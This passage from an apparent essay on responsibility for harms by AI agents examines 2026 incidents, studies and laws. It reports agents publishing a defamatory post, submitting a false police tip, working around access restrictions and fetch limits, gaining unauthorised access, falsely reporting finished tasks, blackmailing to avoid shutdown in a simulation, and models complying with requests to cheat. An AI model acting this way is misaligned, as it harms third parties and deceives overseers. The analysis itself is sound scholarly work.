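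### What remains under every fair description

One gap in criminal law remains under any fair description of the chain. If the user who asked for money had a lawful aim and the people the agent hired knew nothing about the pyramid scheme, no one is guilty of a crime that requires intent. A description that starts when the user handed over the credit card may show that the user was careless, and one that treats the developer as a single party may show that the developer was reckless, but neither shows an intention to commit the crime. A court that described the events differently just to find intent would violate the principle of legality.

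The moral gap is complete only when everyone was careful, as in the case of the piano buyer whose agent kept writing to the seller at night after the seller had mentioned his seizures. Counting more parties or tracing the chain further back does not close the gap if none of them did anything wrong. The gap concerns only blame, since on Kiener's view the buyer and the developer may still have to answer to the seller. Calling the seizure an accident would remove the gap, but only by ignoring the seller's warning.

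If the user in version 2 set no sensible limits, or the developer never tested for theft, then at least one of them is to blame on any fair description, so the theft does not leave a complete gap. A partial gap may remain if carelessness deserves less blame than the theft seems to call for. Its size depends on how obvious the danger was to each of them, since ignoring an obvious danger deserves much more blame than overlooking a remote possibility.

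## What the people in the chain could have foreseen

Invented cases like the bank theft can't show how obvious a danger was, because whoever makes up the story also decides what everyone in it knew. Three real cases from 2026 left a record of what the people involved knew.

| | Attack on Scott Shambaugh | False tip to Philadelphia police | *Agents of Chaos* experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who instructed the agent? | An anonymous operator | Anthropic | The agents' owners and other people who could message them |
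| Who built it? | OpenClaw's developers and several AI companies | Anthropic | OpenClaw's developers and two AI companies |
| Who ran it? | The operator | Anthropic | The researchers |
| What did they know beforehand? | The operator knew that nobody read the agent's posts before they appeared | The company knew that the agent would act on random webpages | The researchers were looking for failures |
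| Who answered afterwards? | The operator, anonymously, after six days | Anthropic, after nearly twelve weeks | The researchers, by publishing the results |

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of bias and "gatekeeping". About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

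The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh quotes their account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to blog frequently about its work and its exchanges with other programmers. The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was published. One line of the account reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which fits the rest only if the operator left out a "not".

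If the account is true, the case resembles version 2 of the bank theft, in which the user says only "make money". The operator could hardly have predicted this particular post, since Shambaugh knows of no earlier attack of this kind. But they had set up an agent to write in public about real people, with nobody checking the posts, and could easily have foreseen that it might publish something false or hurtful about one of them.

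The file that defined the agent's personality made the attack more likely. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down". It also included "Don't be an asshole", so if the operator wrote that line, they had already considered that the agent might treat people badly. We can't be sure who wrote each line, because an OpenClaw agent can edit its own personality file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" first appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the file and the agent changed or added other parts. If so, the attack was harder to foresee, but the operator still chose to run an agent that could rewrite its own instructions.

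The operator also passed up chances to find out more. When the agent reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". Because the operator had told the agent to stop asking, their ignorance is a poor excuse. They ran the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak their personal data, but apparently took no similar care to protect anyone else.

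The companies that built the models knew of a related danger. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had already published a simulation in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled a plan to shut it down. Tests of 16 models from several developers also found harmful behaviour. But the operator kept switching between models from different companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the model behind the attack as unknown.

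Once the attack was online, the operator no longer needed foresight, because they learned of the negative reaction. They told the agent "you should act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack appeared. The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed up. The operator was in much the same moral position as the man in *R v Miller*, who woke to find his mattress on fire and went to sleep in another room.

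The operator's apology, as quoted by The Decoder, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh got a better answer from the news site Ars Technica, which had covered the story using quotations that an AI tool made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. In both cases someone let software publish claims about Shambaugh without checking them, but readers of Ars Technica knew whom to hold responsible.

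Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat session at 5%. The AI Incident Database's copy of another of his posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), includes activity data showing that the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. No human works that long without stopping, but the data do not show what instructions the agent had received. If the operator ordered the attack, this is version 1 and the operator is plainly to blame.

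### One company in every role

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

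Anthropic built the model, gave the instruction and ran the agent. Many employees may have been involved, but no separate developer, deployer or user could share the blame. The problem of many hands is therefore less of an obstacle to assigning responsibility here than in the other two cases.

Nobody at the company could have predicted that the agent would send a tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Any harm is easy to call foreseeable once it has happened, so a fairer test is whether the task alone, without the outcome, would have suggested a precaution. I think it clearly would have, because many webpages contain forms, the obvious task on such a page is to fill in the form, and some forms go to people who will act on them.

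The company could have used copies of the pages or blocked the agent from submitting anything. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company took a similar step after the incident, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic also had earlier evidence from another of its models. NDTV reported on a company document of 11 February 2026 which said that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission during tests. This gave the company some reason to expect unauthorised form submissions too, because the two actions are similar.

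The tip did little damage. The website's records listed it as spam, and it never reached the police. But Anthropic was lucky, because it did not run the spam filter. Detectives might otherwise have spent days on the tip, or a family might have heard there was a new lead.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the agent sent it. They said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. The delay is a separate fault from the tip. A company that cannot predict what its agent will do on a random webpage has more reason to check the agent's actions soon afterwards.

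The tip was one of several incidents that the company disclosed that week. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching webpages

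Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company says the incidents had minimal real-world impact and that it is changing how it trains Claude. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on Anthropic's judgement of how serious the incidents were.

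Knowledge can also be divided between the organisation that builds a model and the one that runs it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic knew more about the model and the institute knew more about the test, but both could understand the danger of asking a model to hack while it was connected to the real internet. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests.

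### When a stranger gives the instruction

In the cases so far, the person who gave the instructions also ran the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that other people could also instruct. They gave six OpenClaw agents isolated virtual machines, email accounts, a chat service and wide freedom to run commands. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

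The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and damaged the systems they ran on. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The researchers were trying to cause failures, so they expected some, but they could hardly have expected that one. The study also describes unsuccessful attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help fake an email.

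Shapira and colleagues distinguish three parties: the owner, who sets up the agent and controls its permissions; the provider, which supplies the model; and non-owners, who can only send the agent messages. They use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, and they treat who is responsible for harm the agent causes as an open question.

Who is to blame depends largely on what the non-owner wanted. A non-owner who deliberately gets an agent to delete someone's files is to blame, like the user in version 1. The owner may also be to blame for letting strangers give orders to an agent with so much power. If the non-owner asks for something harmless and the agent responds destructively, the non-owner is usually least able to foresee this, because they cannot see the agent's permissions or its other instructions. The owner can see both, and the provider can test how the model responds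 to strangers.

Owners may also know less than they think about what their agents have done. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't. An owner who supervises an agent by asking what it has done may therefore get a false answer, and has to check the system directly. MJ Rathbun's operator relied on the agent's blog and on questions such as "what code did you fix?"

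However, the agents in the study rarely acted on their own initiative. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. An owner who had seen this might reasonably expect the agent to ask before doing anything drastic.

### How published failures change what people should expect

Shapira and colleagues were still running their experiment on 10 February 2026, the day before the attack on Shambaugh, so MJ Rathbun's operator could not have read about their case of agents spreading libel among themselves. Someone who sets up a similar agent today can read about both incidents, and would deserve more blame for the same careless setup.

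Publication matters most for developers, who have the staff to follow this research and often carry it out themselves. A developer that ignores published findings can't easily say later that nobody could have known about the risk. Anthropic published further examples of harmful behaviour in July 2026 so that "developers and evaluators can measure similar failures and build targeted safeguards".

A company that tests its models and publishes the results creates evidence against itself, but one that never tests cannot necessarily plead ignorance, because the knowledge condition also covers what people should have known. Once tests have found similar problems in 16 models from several companies, every developer of a comparable model has a reason to test its own.

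It is less clear how much ordinary users could learn from published failures. Few people read a developer's risk reports before asking an agent to book a flight, and those who do may find them reassuring. Anthropic says the behaviour in its hacking incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, and it has reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. A user who believed both statements would not be careless just for trusting the product. More could be expected of MJ Rathbun's operator, who did much of a deployer's job by setting up a virtual machine, several models and a schedule of automatic tasks.

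Published failures also don't show exactly how the next one will happen. Someone who knew about "persistence" could not have predicted which website an agent would misuse, but would have known enough to consider a precaution, such as requiring approval before an agent submits a form. That knowledge would have been less help to the woman whose agent kept messaging the piano seller at night, because nobody had thought to set a restriction for the agent to get around.

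### How common are such harms?

We cannot estimate from these cases how often agents cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A faulty setup had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, or about one incident in 120 million. In the UK institute's test, the rate of unsanctioned actions was about one in five.

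None of these figures measures the risk that an ordinary user faces. In many of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no internet access and so no opportunity to break into anything, while in the institute's test, a model without its usual safeguards was trying to hack. The company's first search of its own records also missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

The public record is also selective. Shambaugh recognised that an AI agent had written the attack, and he had the time and skill to investigate it and publish a reply. Someone else might have assumed an angry programmer had written it. We know about the Philadelphia tip because Anthropic reported it, and a company that kept quiet about a similar mistake would not appear in the record.

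In both the Shambaugh and Philadelphia cases, somebody skipped an obvious precaution. This may be because most harm from agents involves carelessness, or because careless cases are easier to notice. An injury like the piano seller's would be especially hard to find, since he might never learn that the polite messages he received every night came from software.

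## How people assign blame and how they instruct machines

Real incidents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which details decide whom people blame. An experiment can change one detail and keep the rest the same, as Carro and Lagnado did with their version of the bank theft. They found that people blamed a user less for a vague instruction than for an explicit one. Another group of researchers gave people the chance to earn money dishonestly through a machine and found that they cheated more when they could instruct it vaguely. If the two findings are connected, anyone who wants to profit from a theft has a reason to give a vague instruction such as "make money".

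### Blame for the bank theft

In Carro and Lagnado's story, Henry Brown uses a popular AI system, which hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank. Participants in the UK and the US rated each party from 0 to 100 for how much it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. Fifty people took part in the first of the five online experiments and about 160 in each of the others. Each participant read only one version of the story.

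The table gives the average blame in three of the experiments.

| What the story says | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the theft | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| The user sets only the goal | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
| The AI sets its own goal | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| The user orders the theft, and the developer had ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
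| The user sets only the goal, and the developer had tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| The user orders the theft, and the AI has two parts | 93 | 48 (language model), 50 (acting tool) | not in the story |
| The user sets only the goal, and the AI has two parts | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (acting tool) | not in the story |

The first three rows match the three versions of the bank theft. When Brown told the system to infiltrate the accounts, participants blamed him far more than the AI. When he only asked it to "generate money quickly", they blamed the AI more. They also rated his ability to foresee the losses at 42, compared with 81 when he told it to infiltrate the accounts.

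The wording of Brown's instruction may not explain the whole difference. Brown is described as "a malicious user" only in the story where he orders the theft. The goal-only story includes the details that he never asked for a crime and that the AI "took the initiative", so participants can more or less read in it whom to blame.

Brown received almost the same blame when he asked for nothing. In that story he had only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the AI decided by itself that money would increase its influence. He hardly seems to deserve as much blame for this as for setting an agent to work. Some participants may have blamed him just for being involved. Ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so many must have been far from the average of 49.

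Participants rated the AI as better able to foresee the losses when it chose the theft itself (69) than when Brown ordered it (52), although it hacked the same bank in both stories. Perhaps some of them first decided whom to blame and then rated foresight to match.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. When the AI set only the goal, it received 26 points of blame, compared with 50 for Brown when he gave the same instruction. Brown received 94 for choosing the theft, compared with 74 for the AI. When the instruction explicitly ordered the theft, blame for carrying it out fell to 47 for the AI but only to 87 for Brown. This difference makes sense if participants assumed that Brown could refuse and the AI could not, though many AI agents would refuse an order to rob a bank.

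### Adding a developer or dividing the AI

The fourth experiment added the developer. In the goal-only story, the developer had not tested the system properly, and experts said that with better tests the developer could have anticipated the failure. Participants blamed the developer more than the AI. They gave Brown only 36 points, even though the story now said he had left the system unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

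In the other story, the developer's tests had shown that the system could find ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. Participants blamed the developer about as much for this as for testing too little, so they seem to think a developer cannot escape blame by failing to look for a danger.

In the fifth experiment, everyone acted as before, and the story only added an explanation that an AI agent consists of a language model, which works out the steps, and a tool that carries them out. Brown's blame for the goal-only instruction was 28, down from 50 in the second experiment.

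These comparisons are flawed because the stories in the second experiment mention Brown's political campaign and the later ones do not. The first experiment is a better baseline because it used the goal-only story without the campaign. Brown's average blame there was 45. Describing the AI as two parts lowers his blame by 17 points from that figure, a difference that chance still would not easily produce. Adding the developer lowers it by 9 points, which could well be chance.

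Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible even when the AI played the main part. But the developer in these stories was always at fault. The results therefore show that people will blame a careless developer when they hear about one, but not how people would assign blame in the piano case, where the user and the developer both took care and an agent's messages at night still led to a seizure. When the goal-only story included only a user and an AI, participants put more of the blame on the AI, which in Lauwaert and Oimann's view cannot deserve any.

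### When nobody knows who decided

Other experiments seem to contradict these results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to judge a two-member team that processes bank loans and makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story does not reveal which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants held a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. Even when they imagined themselves as the employee, they took more responsibility if their teammate was an AI.

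Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People assume that an AI works within limits set by others, so they think the human had more freedom to act differently. The same idea explains the bank results. In their goal-only story, Carro and Lagnado state that the AI decided "autonomously", and participants blamed it accordingly. The loan stories don't specify whether the AI acted autonomously, so participants assumed the human was in charge.

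In most real cases, outsiders do not know how much an agent decided by itself, so the person who ran it benefits if others believe it acted alone, whether or not it did. After the attack on Shambaugh, the agent's operator said that it had acted alone, and nobody could fully check this claim. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people blame an AI more for a moral wrong when they see it as having a humanlike mind. This finding supports Danaher's worry that companies could design robots to attract the blame.

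### How people ask a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied the people who give the instructions. Participants in the US watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest report of the ten rolls earned 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. Among those who used a machine, the proportion who were honest depended heavily on how they instructed it.

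| How participants reported the rolls | Proportion who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number, such as "if it is a 2, report a 6" | About 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's wish to think of themselves as honest, which is hard to do while writing a rule that reports twos as sixes. Turning a dial towards profit lets them get the same result without spelling out the lie.

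The figure for the dial is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it looks. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would have had about a 14% chance of being counted as honest. The experiment found almost exactly that rate. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting without meaning to cheat much, or at all.

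However, random choice cannot explain everything. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible. That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial, twice what random choice would produce. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting cheats.

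A more important difference between the dial and an instruction like "make money" is that participants could earn more from a fixed set of dice rolls only by lying about them. A participant who chose "maximize profit" had in effect ordered the cheating, as the user in version 1 of the bank theft did, but in more comfortable words. The user in version 2 can reasonably hope for honest profits. The dice experiment therefore shows how people behave when they want a dishonest result and can ask for it indirectly. It gives no reason to suspect everyone who gives an agent a goal and leaves the means open.

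People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary sentences. When 390 participants wrote such instructions for a language model and for a human helper, they said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating. This is similar to the result for explicit rules and far below the result for the dial. The participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from the machine than from the human.

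Independent readers judged that about 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, mostly because they saw more requests to cheat a little. Some participants hinted at cheating. Scientific American quotes one who told the AI to do what it thought was right but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

### What the machines and the humans did

The researchers then gave the instructions to language models and to other people, who earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Almost all of them followed honest instructions. When the writer wanted as much cheating as possible, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and the people 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

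Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task closer to everyday life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. This time the people writing instructions asked machines for slightly more cheating than they asked of human helpers. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and humans to declare 85%. GPT-4 followed 61% of the requests to declare nothing, while the human helpers followed 26%.

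In the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues, humans and machines both declared the full income 35% of the time when the person instructing them wanted none of it declared. In the other cases, the humans often compromised by declaring part of the income, while the machines rarely did. Many human helpers were willing to cheat for somebody else, but not as much as they were asked to.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Besides GPT-4, Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without further instructions, all four usually complied with requests for full cheating. In the dice task, reminding the three newer models that dishonesty is unfair had little effect. The most effective measure was a sentence at the end of the user's message that explicitly forbade misreporting the rolls. Deployers would find this hard to use in general because they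 would have to anticipate each kind of cheating.

Nobody appears to have repeated the dice and tax experiments with the latest models. The nearest later evidence is *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which tested whether AI agents would obey a chief executive who told them to hide evidence of fraud and violent crime. It ran the test ten times on each model. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok-4 each obeyed half the time.

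Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused every time, although it had complied with 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible at dice. So a model's behavior in one task is a poor guide to its behavior in another. The stakes seem to make a difference, since hiding a violent crime is worse than misreporting a die roll, which costs a researcher a few cents.

For a user who hopes an agent will break the law, the choice of model therefore matters as much as the wording of the instruction, because a vague instruction brings in stolen money only if the agent will steal.

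### Does it pay to be vague?

None of these experiments let people choose between a vague and an explicit instruction and then face somebody's judgement, so none can show that people give vague instructions to avoid blame. The dice players had nobody to answer to, so the only blame they could avoid was their own. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares delegating to AI with sending a drone into a shop to fetch something without paying, which feels different from shoplifting in person. But when Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment, the answers showed no clear pattern.

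Although people apparently exploited the vaguer methods when they had them, they did not seem to seek them out. In one experiment, participants could either use the machine or report the rolls themselves. The researchers had predicted that more participants would use the machine if they could instruct it by example or by goal, but about half used it whichever method was offered.

A vague instruction also might not fool anybody. The readers who judged the written instructions found more dishonesty in them than the writers admitted to. Carro and Lagnado's participants were lenient towards Brown, but they had no reason to think he hoped for a crime. If the story had included a message from Brown telling a friend that he didn't care where the money came from, they might have blamed him almost as much as if he had ordered the theft. A vague instruction may protect a dishonest user only until someone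 finds out what he wanted.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) provides the closest evidence linking delegation to lower blame. In a laboratory experiment, people who caused harm through a machine avoided punishment more easily than those who caused it through another person. This supports the idea that delegating to a machine gives people some protection from blame, but it does not show whether vague instructions protect them more than explicit ones.

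Using an AI may also fail to reduce blame when the user carries out the act. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could give up some of their own pay to punish a person who had behaved selfishly. They punished the person equally whether the advice had come from an AI or a human. A person who acts on advice still makes the final decision, which may be why blaming the adviser doesn't reduce the punishment.

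People who want a dishonest result can also get it without giving a suspicious instruction, by choosing an agent likely to produce it. When Köbis and colleagues showed participants the past reports of several agents, participants preferred the dishonest ones, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to appoint someone to share out money tended to pick whoever would give away the least. But the same paper found that delegating to a machine can also make people more cooperative.

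The evidence suggests that people who already want to cheat find it easier when they don't have to tell the machine to cheat, and that observers are likely to blame a user less if the instruction sounds innocent. The prospect of less blame could plausibly encourage people to give vague instructions, but this is untested.

### Can opinions about blame show what people deserve?

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, distinguish who can justly be held responsible from whom people actually hold responsible. They gave 307 participants in the US, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's killer robot, in which either a human pilot or an AI system bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both cases. Many held the AI system itself morally responsible, though hardly any philosopher would recommend this.

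Kneer and Christen point out that people may mistakenly blame a programmer who took every precaution, or excuse a careless one because they have already blamed the robot. We cannot tell from a survey which mistake people are making unless we know independently who was at fault.

On the traditional view of responsibility, the ratings are only opinions about how much control and knowledge each party had, and participants who gave Brown 49 points for mentioning a political campaign were probably mistaken. The ratings matter more if being responsible depends on our practices of holding people responsible. But quick answers from paid participants are not much like blame in real life, where we usually hear the person's side, argue about it and sometimes change our minds.

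The fifth experiment is a problem for both views. Participants blamed Brown less when they were told that an AI agent has two parts, although nearly every AI agent is built this way and the explanation has no bearing on what he did, wanted or could have foreseen. They would probably not defend the difference if they saw both stories together. Other differences are easier to defend. For example, people may blame a human thief more than an AI because they think the human better understood that stealing was wrong.

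Judgement is also easier in these experiments than in life, because participants know for certain what the user typed and what the AI decided, whereas investigators have to work this out from incomplete records. Carro and Lagnado used a single story about a bank and acknowledge that what people say in a survey may differ from what they would do. For example, jurors might think harder about the number if they really had to send Brown to prison.

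Even so, the experiments show that it is risky to judge users by their instructions alone. Suppose two people type "make money". One hopes for honest profits and has not thought about the risk, while the other hopes the agent will steal and has chosen the words so that he can deny it later. The second is much more to blame because he wanted the theft, but someone who sees only the instruction will blame them equally. Evidence of the difference is likely to be elsewhere in the record, such as which agent they picked, whether they switched off its safeguards and what they did when the money arrived.

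## Whether a legal rule can close the gap

A legislature can decide who pays for a harm or who faces punishment even if philosophers still disagree about blame. Three recent laws do this for machines that act by themselves. California has barred one legal defense, the European Union has rewritten its rules on defective products, and the UK has moved responsibility for self-driving cars from the driver to a company.

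| Law | Who pays or faces punishment? | For what? | What must someone still prove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI | Harm for which civil law already makes them liable | Everything an ordinary claim requires, which usually includes fault |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, which can be a software developer or a company that sells the product under its own name | Death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data | A defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault |
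| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company behind the self-driving system | Failing to meet the conditions of its authorisation, or misleading the regulator about safety | The failure, or the false or missing information |

### California bars an excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants in a civil case from arguing that the AI they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to the user, the deployer and the developer in version 2 of the bank theft, where the user types "make money" and the agent steals the money.

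Air Canada made the best-known attempt at this excuse. Its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. In its 2025 analysis *AB 316*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used such a defence successfully.

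The law may therefore change few results. TechNet, an industry group, objected that it would create strict liability, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316* (2025) that the basis for liability stays the same. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that courts would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, but the final text expressly allows it. A user can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but can still make the stronger argument that nobody in their position could have foreseen the harm.

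More important, defendants may present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", and in law an AI agent is presumably neither. If so, a court has to divide the fault among people and companies and cannot assign a share to the software the way Sun's formula for chains of agents does. But the court can divide only the fault it finds, so if everyone took proper care, an ordinary negligence claim fails and the account holders get nothing from it.

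### Europe makes manufacturers pay without fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), counts software as a product, and its preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose required evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut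 each presumption. It cannot rely on terms of service that disclaim liability.

These rules would help the piano seller. He suffered a personal injury, and he could argue that people are entitled to expect an agent to stop writing to someone at night once he tells it that losing sleep gives him seizures. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had taken care, but it might do so by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That is harder than showing that the developer itself had not thought of the problem, and member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

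The account holders in the bank theft would do worse under the directive. Its preamble says that "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without injury or property damage, does not by itself trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) therefore concludes that the directive does not cover money lost through an AI agent. *Agents IA* also reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October 2026 that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. The directive may therefore compensate the seller, even though the injury may be nobody's fault, but not the account holders, who are more likely to be victims of carelessness.

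The directive also imposes nothing on ordinary users, and it does not cover everyone who builds an agent. The retired engineer who built one alone to buy a piano would probably owe nothing under it, because he neither sold the agent nor used it commercially. The directive also excludes free software that people share outside commercial activity.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims that depend on fault, for example by letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to bring it back. Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law, while the centre-right said the EU's AI Act was enough. Kim van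 Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants the new law to cover testing and development as well. This would fill a gap, because a company can cause harm with a model before putting it on the market.

### Britain moves responsibility to a company

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British government can authorise a car that drives itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must answer for how each authorised car drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat generally commits no offence if the car runs a red light or speeds.

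A regulator can fine the company, order it to change the software or withdraw the authorisation, but the company does not become guilty of speeding in the driver's place. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or holds back what it should have disclosed, and the penalty is heavier if somebody is killed or seriously injured as a result. An injured person can claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 law without proving that anyone was at fault. In 2025 the government expected the 2024 Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

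This is the most complete of the three schemes because it settles who pays, who must keep the system safe and who is free from blame. But it would be hard to copy for general-purpose agents. Regulators can compare a self-driving car with a careful and competent human driver on the same roads, and every car already needs insurance. An agent told to "make money" might trade shares one day and hire a courier the next, and no single standard of competence covers everything it might do.

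### Paying is not the same as being to blame

None of these rules can make a careful person blameworthy. Under European payment rules, for example, a bank usually has to refund a customer for a payment the customer did not authorise. The account holders might therefore get their money back from their own bank, which had nothing to do with the agent. Having to refund them would not make the bank a wrongdoer.

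A liability rule shifts losses between parties, but it also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. In the earlier example, five careful parties each had a 2% chance of failure, and the combined risk was about 9.6%. Suppose a failure costs the victims £100,000. A deployer that pays only for its own failures can expect to pay about £2,000 per task, while one that must pay for any failure in the chain can expect to pay about £9,600. The second deployer has a much stronger reason to work out the total risk and choose safer partners, unless it can recover the money from the others.

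A rule can also create duties that nobody had before. Once the law requires a company to monitor how its cars drive, a company that stops monitoring is at fault, and we can blame it for the crashes that follow. A law can therefore prevent some future responsibility gaps, although it cannot fill one that has already occurred.

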